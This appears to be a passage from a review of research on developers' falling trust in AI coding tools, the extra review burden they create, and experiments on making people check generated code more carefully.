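In surveys, developers' trust in AI tools has fallen as models have improved, whereas it should have risen if working code made people generally confident. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that in the site's annual survey of more than 49,000 developers, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year. The share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33% over the same year, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also quotes Stack Overflow as reporting a fall from 40% to 29%, so the exact level is uncertain, but trust clearly fell. In the same survey, 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 3% trusted it highly. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* adds that the most experienced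 developers were the most sceptical, with 20% expressing strong distrust.

These answers predate the current models, but use has kept growing since. Wu and colleagues report that 31% of developers in the 2025 survey used AI agents, compared with 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

Developers can report low trust and still do little checking, partly because the survey asks about AI tools in general. A developer who has just watched a particular function run has some evidence that it works, and may accept it while still believing that the tool is often wrong.

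Distrusting generated code also doesn't give developers more time to check it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Developers who save time by using an agent may not want to spend it reading the agent's code.

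Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The reason may be that developers who give agents more freedom see more go wrong, as knowing about the problems is unlikely to make people careless.

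### What gets people to check again

Making checks easier is one promising approach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more when verification was easier or the stakes were higher. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) tried this with an editor that shows a program's values as it runs. Three people without the display accepted a faulty suggestion and nobody with it did, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.206). One of the three had not run the code. The suggestion began with a comment that wrongly described it as resolving ties alphabetically.

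Software can also mark the parts of a program that are most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, 2023) tested three versions of a code-completion tool with 30 programmers. One had no highlights, another highlighted the tokens the model had considered least probable, and the third highlighted the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit, according to a separate prediction. As the title indicates, the model's probabilities are not a sufficient guide. A model may assign a high probability to a common mistake, such as leaving out the century rule for leap years, and highlights based on probability would then miss it.

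Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code has had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 28 students in which telling them increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. The much larger experiment by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues found no effect on decisions, but its participants only had to accept or reject a revision, while the students had to repair the code.

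People also rely less on an AI's answer when they have to work on the problem before seeing it, according to research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. The extra effort would cancel some of the time saved by using a model. The research was on AI decision aids, so the benefit for programmers is uncertain.

An automatic second reviewer may not help people find the most serious faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what is probably the same experiment. The generated reviews changed where the developers looked and helped them find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of severe problems they found, save time or make them more confident. There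 seems to be no comparable experiment on adding a second human reviewer for generated code.

No experiment seems to have measured whether requiring people to write tests makes them more careful. The kind of test would matter too, as the message-signing example shows. Wu and colleagues found that developers who checked edge cases were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. Those who inspected the exact code changes were more careful about four types of action. But people who are careful in one respect may be careful in others, so this doesn't show that requiring either habit would help.

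Asking the model to improve its own code had clearer results. Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of their participants' Copilot sessions and added a request to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the programs that failed to check the server's identity. It did not mention three of the missing protections in the Gmail task.

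Developers have to think to ask about security, and only two of the 44 deliberately raised it with Copilot during the experiment. One asked Copilot to double-check its code, and it removed a setting that would have made the code trust any server. The other received useful advice about storing passwords and access keys but finished the task without acting on it.
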